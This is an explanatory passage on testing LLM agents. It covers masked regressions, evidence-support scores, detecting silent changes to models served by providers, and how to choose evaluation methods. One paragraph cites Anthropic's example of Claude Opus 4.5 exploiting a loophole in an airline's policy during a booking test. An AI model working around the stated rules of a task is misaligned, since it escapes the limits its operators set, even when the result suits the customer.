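Counts of retries and fallbacks can rise without a regression, for example when users ask harder questions, so a developer should compare them on a fixed set of tasks as well as in live use. The counts also don't include backups that make no tool calls, most importantly the model answering from its own knowledge.

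Checking whether the retrieved pages support the answer can fill that gap. In the stale-search example, the agent names the new chief executive but every page it found names the old one, so this check would flag the answer. Li and colleagues automated a rough version by calculating the share of an answer's sentences that closely resemble some retrieved text. Average support was at most 20% at any difficulty level, partly because failed runs lowered the average. On ten runs, the score agreed only moderately with a model that judged the evidence directly, so it is better for choosing which runs to read than for deciding which are faulty.

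*LiveBrowseComp* traces where the key information in each search query first appeared. For more than half of the queries, it first appeared in the model's own output rather than in a retrieved page. Even when the agents retrieved a page that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An answer that matches a retrieved page may therefore still have come from the model, with the search only confirming it. Only a test in which the model can't use its own knowledge can show whether the search tool could have found the answer alone.

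### Detecting silent changes to the model

Testing after every update works only if the developer knows about the update. Many agents use a model that another company runs, and that company may change it without notice. Developers can use several methods to try to detect such changes from the model's output.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which a model scores two possible next tokens almost equally. They set the model's *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it should always pick the highest-scoring token. When two tokens are tied, small variations in the computation can still change which one the model picks. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

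The researchers find these prompts by sending the model many very short inputs, three times each, and keeping those whose replies differ. They sample five of the chosen prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check uses only three replies per prompt, or 15 in all.

The researchers tested the method on nine small models that they had altered by known amounts. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it rated the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the alteration was one extra training step. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also uses only the model's replies scored 61% at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%.

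Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The true number of changes is unknown, so we can't tell how many the method missed. The method also can't be used on every service. In a broader survey of 131 services, the researchers found suitable prompts on 78%, and some services hide the part of the output that the method needs.

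A fault that affects only some requests is harder to catch. One of the bugs behind the complaints about Claude in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, so a check of 15 replies would include only two or three faulty ones on average. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that detected a provider swapping in a different model for 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents. The method also met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services. But it scores the replies on the tester's own computer, which probably requires a copy of the model, and companies such as Anthropic don't release theirs.

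Other methods compare longer pieces of text. *You've Changed* (2025) measures features of a model's writing and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to judge whether they have shifted. This test compares whole distributions rather than just their averages.

All of these methods can detect a change, but they can't show whether a capability was lost. A new chip or a better model could trigger them, and none can detect a stale search tool. Developers can use an alarm to decide when to run other tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) shows why those tests should cover the developer's own tasks. In a small manual check of several Claude models, database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke. One function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a security-related test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may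 have made a silent change, though ordinary variation could also explain a single changed result.

### Whether to test the final result first

Practitioners often advise developers to start with the final result. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends treating the agent as a black box and checking whether it met the user's goal. When a task fails, the developer records the earliest step that went wrong and then tests the steps that fail most often. In its example of an agent that queries databases, 12 failures occurred between writing a query and running it, while two occurred between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

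This order makes sense for a new agent, which usually has plenty of visible failures. Fixing them helps users more than repairing a part whose backup works well. But the method uses only failed tasks to find faulty components, and tasks affected by a masked regression still succeed, so a developer could follow the advice perfectly and never examine the stale search tool.

Anthropic warns that testing the path an agent takes can fail good work, and the same objection applies to testing components. In the company's example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises developers not to require a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks. An agent can also be right to skip a tool. Anthropic's tests for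 web search include questions, such as who founded Apple, that the model should answer without searching.

The objection is a good argument against grading an agent on whether it followed a prescribed path. It applies much less to a proof test, which changes the available pathways but lets the agent use any method that remains and grades only the final answer. It also doesn't apply to recording the path without grading it. If an agent stops using a tool because it has found a better method, a developer can see the change in the record and decide whether the tool still matters.

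Permission checks are worth grading anyway, because a valid tool call can still be wrong if the user did not approve it (hamel.dev).

### Choosing methods

A small team should start by testing the final result, as practitioners advise. Anthropic suggests using 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The team should also log every tool error, retry and fallback from the beginning, because logging takes little effort and nobody can recover records that were never kept.

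The next priority is a short proof test of each important pathway. About 15 questions per version can reveal a collapse from 95% to 50%, so testing search, memory and knowledge on two versions takes about 90 runs. The team can run these tests after each update and whenever a monitor detects a silent change in the model. Tests this small will miss a ten-point decline, as would a whole-agent test of the same size. A small team can probably do without behavioural fingerprints until someone measures how well they detect known faults.

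For a high-stakes deployment, such as an agent that manages medical records, the larger tests are worth running. The developer should use enough runs to detect the smallest decline that matters, test pairs of pathways, and test each safeguard in an isolated copy with the others disabled. If any solo score falls, the developer should delay the release, even if the overall success rate is unchanged, unless they can show that the agent doesn't need that pathway.

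Bhardwaj's system has three possible verdicts, including "inconclusive", so it can report uncertainty that a forced yes or no would hide. For example, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs has an observed success rate of 90%, but 50 runs are too few to show that its true rate is at least 85%. The system calls this result inconclusive and leaves the release decision to a person. At the same success rate, 200 runs would be enough to pass.

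The developer should also measure how well the tests work by breaking components on purpose, as in the layer-by-layer and tool-fault experiments, and counting how many faults each method catches. Some of these faults should come from the agent's own history, since Zhang and colleagues' tests caught the faults the researchers had designed but missed two real ones. Running the same tests on an unchanged agent would give the false-alarm rate. Depending on those results, behavioural comparison may be worth using in a high-stakes deployment, because it can flag changes that nobody thought to test for.
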